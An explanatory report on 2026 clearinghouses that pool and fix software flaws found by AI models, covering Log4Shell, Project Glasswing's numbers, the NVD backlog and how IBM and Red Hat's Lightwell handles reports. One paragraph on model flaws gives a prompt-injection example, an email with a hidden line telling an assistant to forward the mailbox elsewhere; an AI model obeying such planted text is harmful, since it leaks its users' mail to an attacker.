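# Clearinghouses for sharing AI security vulnerabilities and mitigations

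## What does a vulnerability clearinghouse do, and which flaws does it handle?

A vulnerability clearinghouse is a body that receives reports of security flaws from many organisations, checks, merges and ranks them, and sends back fixes, often before the public learns about the flaws. A vulnerability, or flaw, is a weakness that an attacker can use to make a system do something its owner does not want. Several clearinghouses appeared in 2026, after AI models began to find flaws faster than programmers could fix them. These clearinghouses include Lightwell, a paid service of IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat; Athena, a coalition under the software company Chainguard; Akrites, a project of the non-profit Linux Foundation; and Gold Eagle, a US government programme.

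Most of the clearinghouses' work concerns open-source software, whose code anyone may read, use and change. Programs rely on dependencies, which are packages written by other people, so a flaw in one popular package affects thousands of products at once. The few people who can fix it at the source are the package's maintainers. Many of them are unpaid volunteers, and they have no list of who uses the package.

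### The Log4Shell case

Log4j is a free package that Java programmers use to record what their programs do. In 2013 its volunteer maintainers accepted a user-written feature that let Log4j look up data through a Java directory service. The feature contained a flaw that later became known as Log4Shell. According to the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache Log4j CVEs*, an attacker who controlled the text of a log message could make the program fetch code from a server and run it. If the program logged what visitors typed into a form, typing the right string could be enough.

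The fullest account of what happened next is the *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was created on President Biden's order to study major cyber incidents. On 24 November 2021, a security engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw by email to the Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit behind Log4j. This was coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can fix a flaw, and the public hears once a fix is ready or a deadline has passed. The parties often also agree on an embargo, a period when everyone who knows of the flaw keeps it secret. Apache judged an embargo impractical because so many people used Log4j, and its developers worked on the fix in public.

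They added the fix to the public code on 5 December, without a security warning. On 9 December a Chinese security firm posted a partly redacted screenshot of an attack on WeChat, and the same day a tweet linked to working attack code (Haynes 2022, *Log4j Proved Public Disclosure Still Helps Attackers*). On 10 December Apache rushed out a patch (a corrected version of the software) and published the flaw's CVE number, its identifier in the public list of known vulnerabilities. Analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds severity ratings to that list, rated the flaw 10.0, the highest possible score.

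Many companies could not just install the patch. Some ran versions of Java too old for the newest Log4j, so the Apache Software Foundation wrote backports, which are fixes rewritten for older versions still in use. It lists Log4j 2.17.0 as the repaired release for Java 8, 2.12.3 for Java 7 and 2.3.1 for Java 6. Other companies had bought products that contained Log4j and had to wait for the seller to fix them. Meanwhile they used other mitigations, a term that covers patches and anything else that reduces the harm a flaw can do. Engineers told the Board that they had deleted the faulty file, blocked outgoing connections, set web firewalls to drop suspicious requests and taken machines off the network.

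Thousands of security professionals did this at the same time, for hundreds of millions of potentially affected devices. Nobody could tell them which products contained Log4j. Some organisations kept software bills of materials, which list a program's components, but none of the groups the Board interviewed had found Log4j that way. Many responders first heard of the flaw on Twitter, then had to sort through advice from researchers, vendors, reporters and governments. On 13 December the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) opened a public list of affected products, which outside researchers helped to fill in. One federal department spent 33,000 hours protecting its networks. The Board learned of no significant attack on critical infrastructure, though it warned that nobody collects such data centrally. The best-documented burden of Log4Shell is therefore the work of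 responding to it.

*Summer of Clearinghouses*, an essay by Chainguard, which sells the remedy, blames a hundred thousand security teams that each searched for the same code, wrote the same firewall rule by hand, and started over when the first patch proved incomplete. The number looks rhetorical, but the Board's interviews confirm the duplication. Chainguard also claims that the disclosure itself worked, which is too generous. The fix was public for four days before anyone issued a warning, and the Board thought it reasonable to suppose, though it could not verify, that the WeChat post came from someone who had studied the test release. A clearinghouse could have supplied a tested firewall rule, the backports, and one trusted answer on which version to install, but it could not have told a bank where Log4j was in its own systems.

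### From report to release

The work of a clearinghouse runs through eight steps, though operators differ in the details and some change the order.

The process starts when a member sends the clearinghouse a report on a particular package. In Lightwell's premium tier, the customer names the package or version concerned, according to *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026). A good report resembles the Alibaba engineer's email, which described the flaw, pointed to the faulty code, and included a proof of concept, a demonstration that the attack works. At this stage, only the member and the clearinghouse's staff need to know about the flaw.

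The staff then validate the report by checking that the flaw is real. They may need more detail from the member, but they have no reason yet to tell anyone else. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026), a former head of security for the Go programming language, argues that validation is now the bottleneck. Valsorda thinks a maintainer's security inbox is about as noisy as the raw output of a language model, and that outsiders can help sort reports only if the maintainer already trusts them. If that is right, a clearinghouse saves maintainers work only once they trust its verdicts enough not to redo the tests.

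The staff then compare and merge reports from different members, who don't need to see one another's. SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026) describes how Athena removes duplicates and batches the remaining findings for maintainers, and reports more than 20,000 findings and 2,000 patches so far across 500 projects. Chainguard reports that the findings rarely overlap but are concentrated in the same few dozen popular libraries. The gap between findings and patches is therefore not a count of duplicates, and batching probably matters more than removing them, because a maintainer receives reports of several different flaws together.

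The clearinghouse ranks flaws to decide which ones its engineers fix first. Validation, merging and ranking are together usually called triage. Public severity scores are of limited help because, as the Cyber Safety Review Board pointed out, they don't reflect how a given organisation uses the software. The clearinghouse and its members therefore need to exchange information. Rudra (2026) explains in *Red Hat's Lightwell Doesn't Wait for Upstream Maintainers to Act* that members of Lightwell's premium tier say which flaws matter most to them and learn when a fix will arrive. More recently, IBM (2026) has warned that AI agents can combine several lower-risk weaknesses into one serious attack, so a list sorted by individual severity can put some dangerous flaws near the bottom.

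Someone must also notify the maintainer, who receives the description, the evidence and, ideally, a proposed fix. On GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code, the notice is a private report that leaves no public trace, as Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA* describes. For Athena, Chainguard passes each finding to Akrites, whose shared response team contacts the maintainer, so that the maintainer hears from one known partner instead of many strangers. Chainguard hands over the finding only after it has built a fix and put protections in place. This spares the maintainer some work, but coalition members can have protection before the maintainer has heard of the problem. Red Hat also writes its patch first, then consults the upstream project (the original project whose code companies repackage) before it builds the corrected package.

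Preparing fixes and other mitigations takes the most engineering. Programmers write the patch and its backports, build the corrected package and sign it digitally so that customers can check where it came from. Meanwhile, companies that run networks and firewalls can write rules that block the attack without changing the faulty program. They need the technical details to do this, and the clearinghouse shares those under embargo. The protection therefore extends only to those the operator has vetted. Chainguard adds that no network rule will be written unless the partners include a network operator.

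When the embargo ends at release, the public gets the CVE entry, the advisory and the upstream fix, while members get the packages and rules that the partners have prepared. Timing matters because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. In Chainguard's own experiments, an advisory became a working attack in under an hour. The company wants every protection to go live at the moment of disclosure. IBM (2026) announced a similar aim for Lightwell in July, with network rules, cloud systems and software pipelines all updating together. Both announcements describe designs and include no measured results.

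The next step is follow-up, and Log4Shell shows why it matters. The first patch was incomplete. Apache's team initially rated the remaining flaw as low in severity, then raised it to critical, according to HackerOne, a company that runs reporting programmes for outside hackers. Versions 2.16.0, 2.17.0 and 2.17.1 followed by the end of the year. By 29 December, the fixes were so hard to track that *Log4j 2 Security Vulnerabilities Update Guide* (McRee, 2021) included a table of which release fixed which flaw on which version of Java. A clearinghouse would send such corrections to its members, publish them for everyone else, and press the upstream project to adopt the lasting repair. Customers would still have to install the fixes themselves, and the Board expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain for a decade or longer.

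### Neighbouring institutions

Several older institutions do part of this work. A public database such as the NVD describes flaws, generally after disclosure, but does not fix them. An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) lets member companies in one sector warn each other about threats, whether or not a software flaw is involved. In a bug bounty, an organisation pays outsiders who find flaws in its own products or systems. An incident repository such as the AI Incident Database records harm that has already happened, including wrongful arrests and fatal car crashes.

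The term "clearinghouse" has no fixed definition. Chainguard also applies it to the NVD, and considers the clearinghouses of 2026 new because they handle flaws that nobody has disclosed yet.

### Three meanings of "AI vulnerability"

The phrase "AI vulnerability" is harder to define, because people use it for problems that have little in common. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) examined the AI Vulnerability Database, a volunteer collection with a single classification for software bugs, stolen models, biased outputs and poor accuracy. One report in the database concerns a model that rates the mood of a text and gave biased ratings to a neutral sentence about where a film was shot. A firewall rule would not correct that bias. For security flaws, the useful distinction is between flaws that AI finds, flaws in AI software,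 and flaws in a model's behaviour.

An AI-found flaw is a vulnerability in ordinary software that an AI model discovered. Red Hat cites a count by the AI company Anthropic, whose Mythos Preview model identified nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity flaws in open-source code. Log4Shell would count as an AI-found flaw if a model had found it instead of an engineer, but the patch would have been the same. IBM, Chainguard and the Linux Foundation designed their clearinghouses for this kind of flaw. In Akrites' *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, the founding companies say their reason is that a machine can now find in minutes what used to take an expert weeks.

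AI software can also contain ordinary code flaws. A model-serving program, for example, loads a language model and answers requests over a network. If its programmers forgot to check who is sending an administrator's command, a stranger can take over the server without involving the model. A clearinghouse can treat such a program like any other package, because it has versions, maintainers and a line of code to correct. IBM's *Lightwell* (2026) includes AI frameworks in the service's scope. However, the 400 or so previously unknown flaws that IBM announced in October were in Java libraries, while much AI software is in Python, where Lightwell's coverage is still at an early stage.

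A model flaw is a weakness in the behaviour of an AI model or agent. Suppose a company's assistant reads incoming email, and a stranger sends a message with a hidden line telling it to forward the mailbox to another address. If the assistant obeys, the attacker gets the email without exploiting a bug in any program. A maintainer has no faulty line to correct and no older release to backport a fix to, and the same message may or may not work against another company's model. Krawczyk and colleagues note that attacks on AI systems often do not fit the categories that security teams use to exchange information. A clearinghouse for model flaws would need different reports, tests and remedies from those that Lightwell and its rivals have built.

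## Why did companies start building clearinghouses in 2026?

In the spring of 2026, software flaws became much easier to find, and the work of fixing them did not keep up. Serious flaws in well-tested code had been hard to find because few people had the skill, but AI models removed much of that obstacle within months. Reports then piled up at the later steps, from validating the flaws to installing the patches, and companies set up clearinghouses to share that work.

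### What the models found

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release publicly because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. One of the first flaws found was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old bug in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

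Anthropic's May 2026 update, *Project Glasswing*, reports that the partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software in the first month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. In June, Anthropic expanded the project to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

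The latest total, reported in The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), is far larger. Anthropic counts at least 129,000 verified flaws from Glasswing between April and July, plus 5,500 from its own scans of open-source code up to October. More than 33,000 of these had a high or critical rating. The Glasswing number comes from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Outsiders cannot check the number because, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*, when a company such as Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own product and quietly patches it, nothing appears in Anthropic's public records.

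By late May, Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which it rated high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed 1,587 as real but only 1,094, or 62% of those checked, as high or critical. The figure of nearly 3,900 serious open-source flaws that Red Hat cites is a projection that applies the 62% rate to all 6,202, most of which nobody had yet checked.

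Anthropic (2026) has since updated its public dashboard, which on 2 November gave these counts for flaws of every severity:

| Step | Findings |
| --- | --- |
| Claude models proposed | 37,966 |
| Outside firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Outside firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Projects patched | 629 |

Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without the outside review and may include false ones, so the rows are not successive stages of a single process. Still, the firms had reviewed only about one proposed flaw in six, and projects had patched about one reported flaw in eight. Some flaws remain unpatched because patches take time and many reports are recent.

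The main critic of these numbers is Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) uses Anthropic's ledger of individual findings, which marks only 217 as fixed. Garrity compares that number with all 37,966 proposed flaws, which is unfair to Glasswing because maintainers have never seen most of them. Most of the 5,087 reported flaws do remain open, with 4% fixed according to the ledger and 12% according to the dashboard. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that Anthropic's two records also disagreed in September, with 421 patches in one and 202 in the other.

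OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), published on 22 June, describes the company using its models to find and patch critical flaws in network infrastructure, widely used browsers and operating systems, including Linux and FreeBSD. The announcement also introduced the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work, and presented patching, rather than discovery, as the next goal. OpenAI's programme page describes two flaws, one that Google has fixed and another that is still under coordinated disclosure.

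### The arithmetic of a backlog

Finding more flaws does not by itself make software safer, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose AI models find 1,000 real flaws a week and programmers fix 300. The backlog grows by 700 a week and reaches 7,000 after ten weeks. If a better model then finds 2,000 flaws a week and programmers still fix 300, the backlog grows by 1,700 a week. If findings instead stay at 1,000 a week and programmers speed up to 1,000 fixes, the backlog stays at 7,000. At 1,200 fixes a week, clearing it would take another 35 weeks.

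The example ignores that some flaws are more dangerous than others and that some findings are duplicates. If only 100 of each week's 1,000 findings matter much, and programmers fix those first, 300 fixes a week may be enough. One patch can also close several duplicate findings. Merging duplicates and ranking flaws by danger can therefore help even when nobody writes patches any faster, if the people doing it can tell which flaws matter.

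Anthropic's own figures show a similar gap. Between early September and early November, the number of proposed flaws rose by 11,813, while the number of patches on the dashboard rose by 208. The comparison exaggerates the gap, since some proposed flaws are false and patches arrive late. But Anthropic says human review is the step that limits how many flaws it can report.

### Where the existing system gave way

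The NVD was the first public institution to cut back. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs it, had "enriched" CVE entries by adding severity ratings and details of the affected products. Without those details, a security team has to work out for itself whether a new entry affects its software. NIST (2026) says the NVD's backlog began in early 2024 and concedes that it never cleared it. Since 15 April 2026, NIST has automatically enriched only entries that meet certain criteria, such as appearing on CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. It moved the backlogged entries from before 1 March into a category called "Not Scheduled". *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) quotes NIST's Harold Booth telling a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there".

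The public system was already failing under an ordinary load, so Mythos is not to blame for this. NIST gave growing submissions as its reason, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that they rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, before Glasswing began. VulnCheck could credit Anthropic with only 442 of the 93,450 CVEs published in 2026 up to early November, or about 0.5%. Most of what the new models have found has not reached the public system yet.

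GitHub, which keeps its own database of security advisories, built up a backlog too. Its staff review each advisory before GitHub sends automatic alerts to projects that use the faulty package, so fewer people learn of a flaw while its advisory waits. Glasswing probably adds more to this backlog than to the CVE list, since Anthropic's findings have led to 503 GitHub advisories and 230 CVE records.

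Maintainers have the most work to do. Anthropic reported in May that several had said they were severely short of capacity, and that some had asked it to slow down its reports to give them more time to design patches. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. At the time of the report, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had sent them. Companies using Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans a customer's own code, had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to the fact that a company can change its own code at once, whereas an open-source fix usually has to go through coordinated disclosure and a volunteer.

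Both laboratories have tried to take some of this work off maintainers. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a project with the security firm Trail of Bits, whose engineers review the models' findings first and help with patches. Anthropic pays six outside firms to reproduce each flaw and write the report. These arrangements spare maintainers some false reports, but each covers only one laboratory's findings, so a maintainer whose package both laboratories scan can still get two reports of the same flaw.

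Delay makes such collisions more likely. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic also repeated many of its own earlier reports, which is partly why its total of reported flaws was lower in November than in October, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). Duplication will probably be worse among dozens of companies that keep their findings secret from one another than within one company that has a single database.

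### Choosing what to fix first

Security teams that cannot fix every flaw have to decide where to start, and severity ratings have become a poor guide because a high rating is little help when nine flaws in ten receive it. Garrity compared the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, and found that Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

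On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, an order that US federal civilian agencies must follow. Agencies now have to fix high-risk flaws quickly and may put off the lower-risk ones. The directive combines and revises two earlier ones, the older of which, from 2019, had set deadlines by severity rating. In place of a single score, agencies now look at four variables, which CyberScoop lists in plain terms:

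- whether the affected system is exposed to the public internet
- whether an attacker can fully automate the attack
- whether the attack gives control of the system
- whether there is evidence that attackers are already using the flaw

For example, an agency might have two flaws to fix. The first has a severity score of 9.8, but it is in a program on an internal machine, and nobody has attacked it. The second scores 7.5, but it affects a public web server, and criminals are already using a script to take over such servers. Under the directive, the agency would start with the second flaw, even though ranking by severity alone would put the first one ahead.

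Two of the four variables concern the flaw itself, and a clearinghouse could assess them once for everybody. The third, evidence of attacks, is also worth pooling, because one victim may see an attack before the others do. The fourth is whether the affected machines face the internet, which only the agency knows.

Better ranking will not be enough if organisations fail to fix even the flaws at the top of the list. CISA, a government agency, keeps a list of exploited flaws that it considers urgent. Organisations had fully fixed 38% of these in 2024 but only 26% in 2025, according to the security company Tenable, which cites Verizon's annual report on data breaches.

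### How fast attackers move

Attackers have also become faster. In March 2026 Mandiant, a security company that Google owns, estimated that attackers now start exploiting a flaw about seven days before its patch is released, on average. This measure, called time-to-exploit, is the number of days from a patch's release to the first known exploitation, averaged over flaws with a known attack.

The average can be minus seven days even if most of the attacks come after a patch is released. For example, if attackers exploited one flaw 30 days before its patch, a second one day after and a third eight days after, the average would be minus seven, but two of the three sets of users would have had time to act. The measure also leaves out the great majority of flaws, which nobody exploits. Attackers are known to have exploited two of the 442 CVEs that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. That low count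 could mean that the flaws are of little use to attackers, as Garrity suspects, or that projects fixed them in time.

Even so, the estimate undermines the usual timetable of coordinated disclosure. According to Anthropic, finders conventionally publish a flaw 90 days after discovery or, if a patch comes sooner, about 45 days after the patch, so that users have time to update. This works if attackers learn of the flaw from the publication, but works badly if they find it independently or use the patch to build an attack while users are still testing the update. AI models help with both. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber beats its predecessor, released in June, on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can turn known flaws into working attacks.

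A clearinghouse can distribute patches faster, which helps against attacks that come after a patch is released. If attacks come earlier, members need another mitigation, such as a firewall rule, which they can have only if a defender found the flaw before the attackers did and shared it. This is the strongest argument for sharing flaws before public disclosure, although Mandiant's figure cannot show how often defenders knew about a flaw before attackers used it.

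### Are false reports still the problem?

A sceptic could answer that much of the maintainers' burden is temporary. In 2025 they complained mostly about "slop", plausible but worthless AI-generated reports. Newer models sort real flaws from false ones much better. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) argues that maintainers have gone from receiving mostly slop to high-quality reports. It cites CyberGym, an academic test on which models found under 20% of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. On Anthropic's dashboard, the share of reviewed findings that the outside firms confirmed has risen to 94.2%. OpenAI says it built GPT-5.6-Cyber partly to judge the severity of new flaws more accurately.

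Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) lets projects opt in to receiving reports straight from the company's strongest models, without human review. Anthropic recommends the service only to projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. In an early result from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity and had yet to assess nine, according to VulnCheck.

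The curl figure and the 94.2% measure different things. The outside firms check whether a bug is real, and Anthropic counts a real bug even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. Curl's maintainers decide whether a reported bug is a security flaw in their program. Curl is also just one carefully maintained project, so the sample is small. Most likely, models now rarely invent bugs but still often misjudge which ones matter, and maintainers have to spend time on reports of bugs that don't matter too.

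The backlog would remain even without false reports, since all 1,000 weekly findings in the example above were valid. A model that makes fewer mistakes saves time on validation, but it also finds more real flaws to fix.

Faster fixing would change the result, and models can also write patches. Many Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview for this. But The Hacker News points to work by the security companies 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written patches can introduce new flaws, so a person who knows the code still has to check them. For open-source software, that person is usually the same maintainer who is already behind on the reports. At Glasswing's launch, Anthropic suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might be the best long-term home for such work. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*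 records that the company has since supported Akrites and Gold Eagle. IBM and Red Hat chose instead to hire engineers and sell the fixes.

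## How does IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell work?

Lightwell is a subscription service for companies that build their own programs from open-source packages. IBM and Red Hat repair the packages, including old versions that companies still run. Customers download the repaired copies from Red Hat's private repositories, and those on the more expensive plan can also report flaws and request particular fixes.

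Red Hat has done this for decades with Linux and the other software in its own products. Lightwell extends the promise to software that Red Hat has never sold. IBM uses more than 62,000 open-source packages and, according to Red Hat, has deep expertise in just over 10,000 of them. In *Red Hat CEO Matt Hicks*, an August interview in CRN, Hicks conceded that Red Hat did not know this other software as well as it knows Linux, and had been unsure whether it wanted to enter the business.

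### From announcement to general release

IBM and Red Hat announced Lightwell on 28 May 2026, seven weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. They committed $5 billion and more than 20,000 engineers to it. According to The Stack's *Red Hat's $5 billion answer to Mythos*, customers with access to Mythos had started to worry about all the open-source code they ran, and Red Hat's offer to secure only its own products did not satisfy them.

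In May, the companies named eleven early adopters, all from finance: the card networks Visa and Mastercard, and the banks JPMorganChase, Citi, Wells Fargo, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs, State Street, BNY and Royal Bank of Canada. CSO Online's *IBM and Red Hat want to become the ‘security clearinghouse’* (2026) describes them as partners in the design phase. In its July release, IBM thanked "design partners" from finance without naming any, so the May list is the best guide to who they were.

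Commercial sales began on 8 July. IBM said the opening catalogue had more than 6,500 repaired packages, mainly for the programming languages Java and Python, and expected it to grow to millions. In August IBM (2026) offered free access to more than 185 research universities and 100 non-governmental organisations and think tanks. On 6 October it announced the 400 or so Java fixes and made Lightwell Clearinghouse, until then a restricted pilot, generally available.

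The news since then has been about where to buy the service. Red Hat announced on 19 November that the cheaper plan was available through Microsoft's online marketplace, according to Targeted News Service. IBM added Amazon's marketplace on 1 December and gave no new figures for flaws or fixes.

### What customers buy

Red Hat's *Get started* (2026) describes two kinds of repository that customers can use on the cheaper plan, Lightwell Network. The "Validated" repositories hold packages that Red Hat has rebuilt from unchanged upstream code, each with a signed record of its origin and a list of its components. The "Remediated" repositories hold packages with backported security fixes. For version 5.3.17 of a library, the first fixed build is numbered 5.3.17.rhlw-00001, and a later fix to the same version produces 5.3.17.rhlw-00002. Red Hat changes only what the fix requires, so customers can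 get it without the new features and incompatibilities of a later release.

To use the service, a customer points its build tools at Red Hat's repositories and installs a certificate that identifies it as a member. The customer must apply the patches itself, as Red Hat's *Scope of Coverage* excludes technical help with this. IBM warns that the effort to prepare for Lightwell "can be significant" and sells a two-week assessment to help.

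Much of this existed before Lightwell. FOSS Force's *Lightwell* (2026) compares the Network to a service from TuxCare, which has patched outdated software for years and supports a wider range of Linux systems. Network customers receive fixes without reporting any flaws, so the plan is more a maintenance service than a clearinghouse. Only the more expensive plan involves the exchange that the word "clearinghouse" implies.

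That plan, Lightwell Clearinghouse, includes everything in the Network. Members can also report flaws and request fixes for the exact versions they run. Red Hat verifies the flaws and coordinates their disclosure. Hicks gave the per-account prices below in August.

| | Lightwell Network | Lightwell Clearinghouse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customer receives | Signed packages, source code, component lists | The same, plus fixes made on request |
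| Customer can submit | No flaws or requests | Flaws, and requests for particular packages and versions |
| Support | Self-service | A technical account manager for security |
| Entry | Open to most companies | Selective |
| Price | Slightly under $1 million | $5 million |

Hicks said Red Hat had set the prices so that no company could do the same work with AI for less. This is a sales argument, and he expects the pricing to change. Before the launch, Red Hat's chief product officer, Ashesh Badani, told The Stack that premium members, who pay the larger sum, would help decide which packages Lightwell covers, and that their number might be limited.

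#### Is the Clearinghouse the same as "Clearinghouse Premier"?

In July, IBM and Red Hat called the more expensive plan "Lightwell Clearinghouse Premier" and sold it only to selected financial companies. They planned to add government, healthcare and telecommunications later. In their October release, they dropped the word "Premier" and did not explain how the two products were related.

Premier and the Clearinghouse are most likely the same product. Both let members submit flaws and request fixes under embargo, and Poireault, who covered the October release, still used the old name, Premier. By mid-November Red Hat listed only the Network and the Clearinghouse. The main evidence against this is that on 26 October IBM was still advertising Premier for preselected customers in critical US infrastructure, with a broader release to follow, but IBM had probably not updated the page.

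The Clearinghouse is "generally available", but Red Hat limits it to "eligible organizations" and has not published the criteria. In July the companies said they had to restrict entry because of legal, geographic and disclosure requirements, which they did not specify. A hospital or a European bank therefore cannot tell from the public documents whether it qualifies. The companies also have not said how many members the Clearinghouse has, or whether all eleven early adopters became paying members. Hicks's interview mentions four of the eleven as Lightwell users: Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo.

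### One flaw, from the bank to the public

The public account of Lightwell covers only part of what happens to a flaw. Suppose a bank's loan system uses version 5.3.17 of a Java library that reads uploaded documents. The bank's AI scanner discovers that a specially prepared document can make the library run an attacker's code. The library's newest release is 7.0, but upgrading would mean rewriting parts of the loan system and retesting all of it.

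#### The report

The bank, a Clearinghouse member, sends Red Hat the library's name and version along with its evidence. It doesn't have to share the loan system's code, because Lightwell works from the file that lists a program's dependencies. Máirín Duffy, a Red Hat engineer, told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) in July that the work usually started this way, with design partners bringing in many flaws they had found, mostly in libraries outside Red Hat's own products.

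At this point the bank and some Red Hat staff know about the flaw. Red Hat's general embargo policy limits such information to people who need it. An older copy of the policy forbids passing the information to a third party without permission from whoever supplied it. Neither IBM nor Red Hat has said whether the Clearinghouse follows the same rules.

Red Hat's Clearinghouse plan includes "applicable anonymized request visibility", which presumably means that members can see one another's requests without seeing who made them. Red Hat does not explain who sees a request, how soon, or in how much detail. If the visible request names the library, every member that reads it can guess that version 5.3.17 has an unfixed flaw.

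#### Validation

According to Duffy, a system of AI agents handles Red Hat's routine triage and repairs and passes difficult cases to human specialists. Hicks added that Red Hat builds working attacks to be confident in its patches. If a patch works, the attack should succeed against the old package and fail against the repaired one.

These agents run partly on models from outside AI companies. If Red Hat sends the library's code and the bank's evidence to a model on another company's servers, that company's systems process the details of an unfixed flaw. IBM has not said where the models run or what data their developers may store.

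#### The backport

The next step is to write a fix for version 5.3.17. A fix for version 7.0 may not work there, since the library's programmers could have reorganised the faulty code in the meantime. An engineer or an AI model has to work out what the fix must achieve and rewrite it for the older code. In *Patch delivery lifecycle*, Red Hat promises automated tests and human validation for every AI-generated patch.

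#### The maintainer

Red Hat contacts the library's maintainer, but its public accounts don't make clear when. According to Poireault, Red Hat does so before building the corrected package. Julio Guijarro, a Red Hat technology chief, told The Stack that fixes go to paying members first and upstream afterwards. Hicks likewise said that it was becoming the default to release patches first to "smaller trusted circles", a practice once reserved for the worst flaws.

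The statements are compatible with Red Hat consulting the maintainer privately early on and submitting the code publicly later, but also with the maintainer hearing nothing until the patch is nearly finished. No public document sets a date for contacting the maintainer.

The timing matters because the maintainer may want a different fix. Josh Bressers, the podcast's host, who used to work on security at Red Hat, remembered upstream projects rejecting patches that had seemed correct and asking for something else. If that happens after the bank has installed Red Hat's version, the bank is running code that differs from the public library, and Red Hat has to maintain the difference or replace the patch. Duffy said Red Hat tries to minimize these differences. Badani said the company does not want to own separate versions while it waits for slow maintainers, and that it might join some of their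 projects to help.

#### Delivery

Red Hat builds the repaired library on its own machines, signs it and places it in the repository as 5.3.17.rhlw-00001. The signature proves where the package came from but not that the fix works, so the bank still tests it before installing it.

The largest gap in the public account is who else gets the package during the embargo. The July release describes embargoes as a feature of Clearinghouse Premier, which suggests that only its members receive early fixes. But Hicks advised customers to start with the Network and to apply a patch when they see it "show up in the embargo". If Network customers do receive embargoed patches, many more customers would get fixes early, possibly including the universities and charities with free access. The Network also supplies source code, so any recipient could compare the repaired library with the public one and see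 what Red Hat had changed.

Some of IBM's partners may also need to know about flaws under embargo. Palo Alto Networks, a maker of firewalls, joined in June to block attacks with network rules, which its engineers cannot write without details of the flaw. IBM named nine other technology partners in July, including Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Nvidia, but has not said which of the ten it tells about embargoed flaws.

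#### Disclosure

For embargoed flaws in general, Red Hat publishes the details and the fix together on an agreed date, or discloses immediately if the information leaks. Under its current policy, it prefers embargoes of less than 45 days but respects the finder's wishes.

In this example, the bank is the finder. If it needs three months to update its loan system, it has a reason to ask that the flaw be kept secret for that long, while everyone outside Lightwell keeps using the faulty library. Red Hat has not said whether a Clearinghouse member can ask for this or whether there is a maximum delay. The Stack reported that, before the launch, Red Hat was still deciding how long non-members would wait, weighing the time customers need to patch, the risk of attacks, and regulators' expectations.

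The public then learns about the flaw, and the upstream project releases its fix. If the maintainer supports only version 7.0, another company that runs version 5.3.17 and doesn't subscribe has to upgrade or write its own backport. Ashley (2026), in *IBM and Red Hat Bet $5B on Curating the Open Source Supply Chain*, worries about this kind of split between a trusted, paid tier of open source and an unsupported one.

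### Do the published results hold up?

The 400 Java fixes are the most important result IBM has announced, but outsiders cannot check them. IBM did not name the libraries, rate the severity of the flaws or give any CVE numbers. It also did not say how many fixes it had submitted upstream or how many the upstream projects had accepted.

Embargoes may explain part of IBM's silence, since naming a library before its fix is public would help attackers, but they do not explain why IBM withholds the totals. Anthropic publishes counts of the flaws it has reported and the patches that followed, which let Garrity find contradictions in its records. Lightwell has published nothing that critics could check in the same way.

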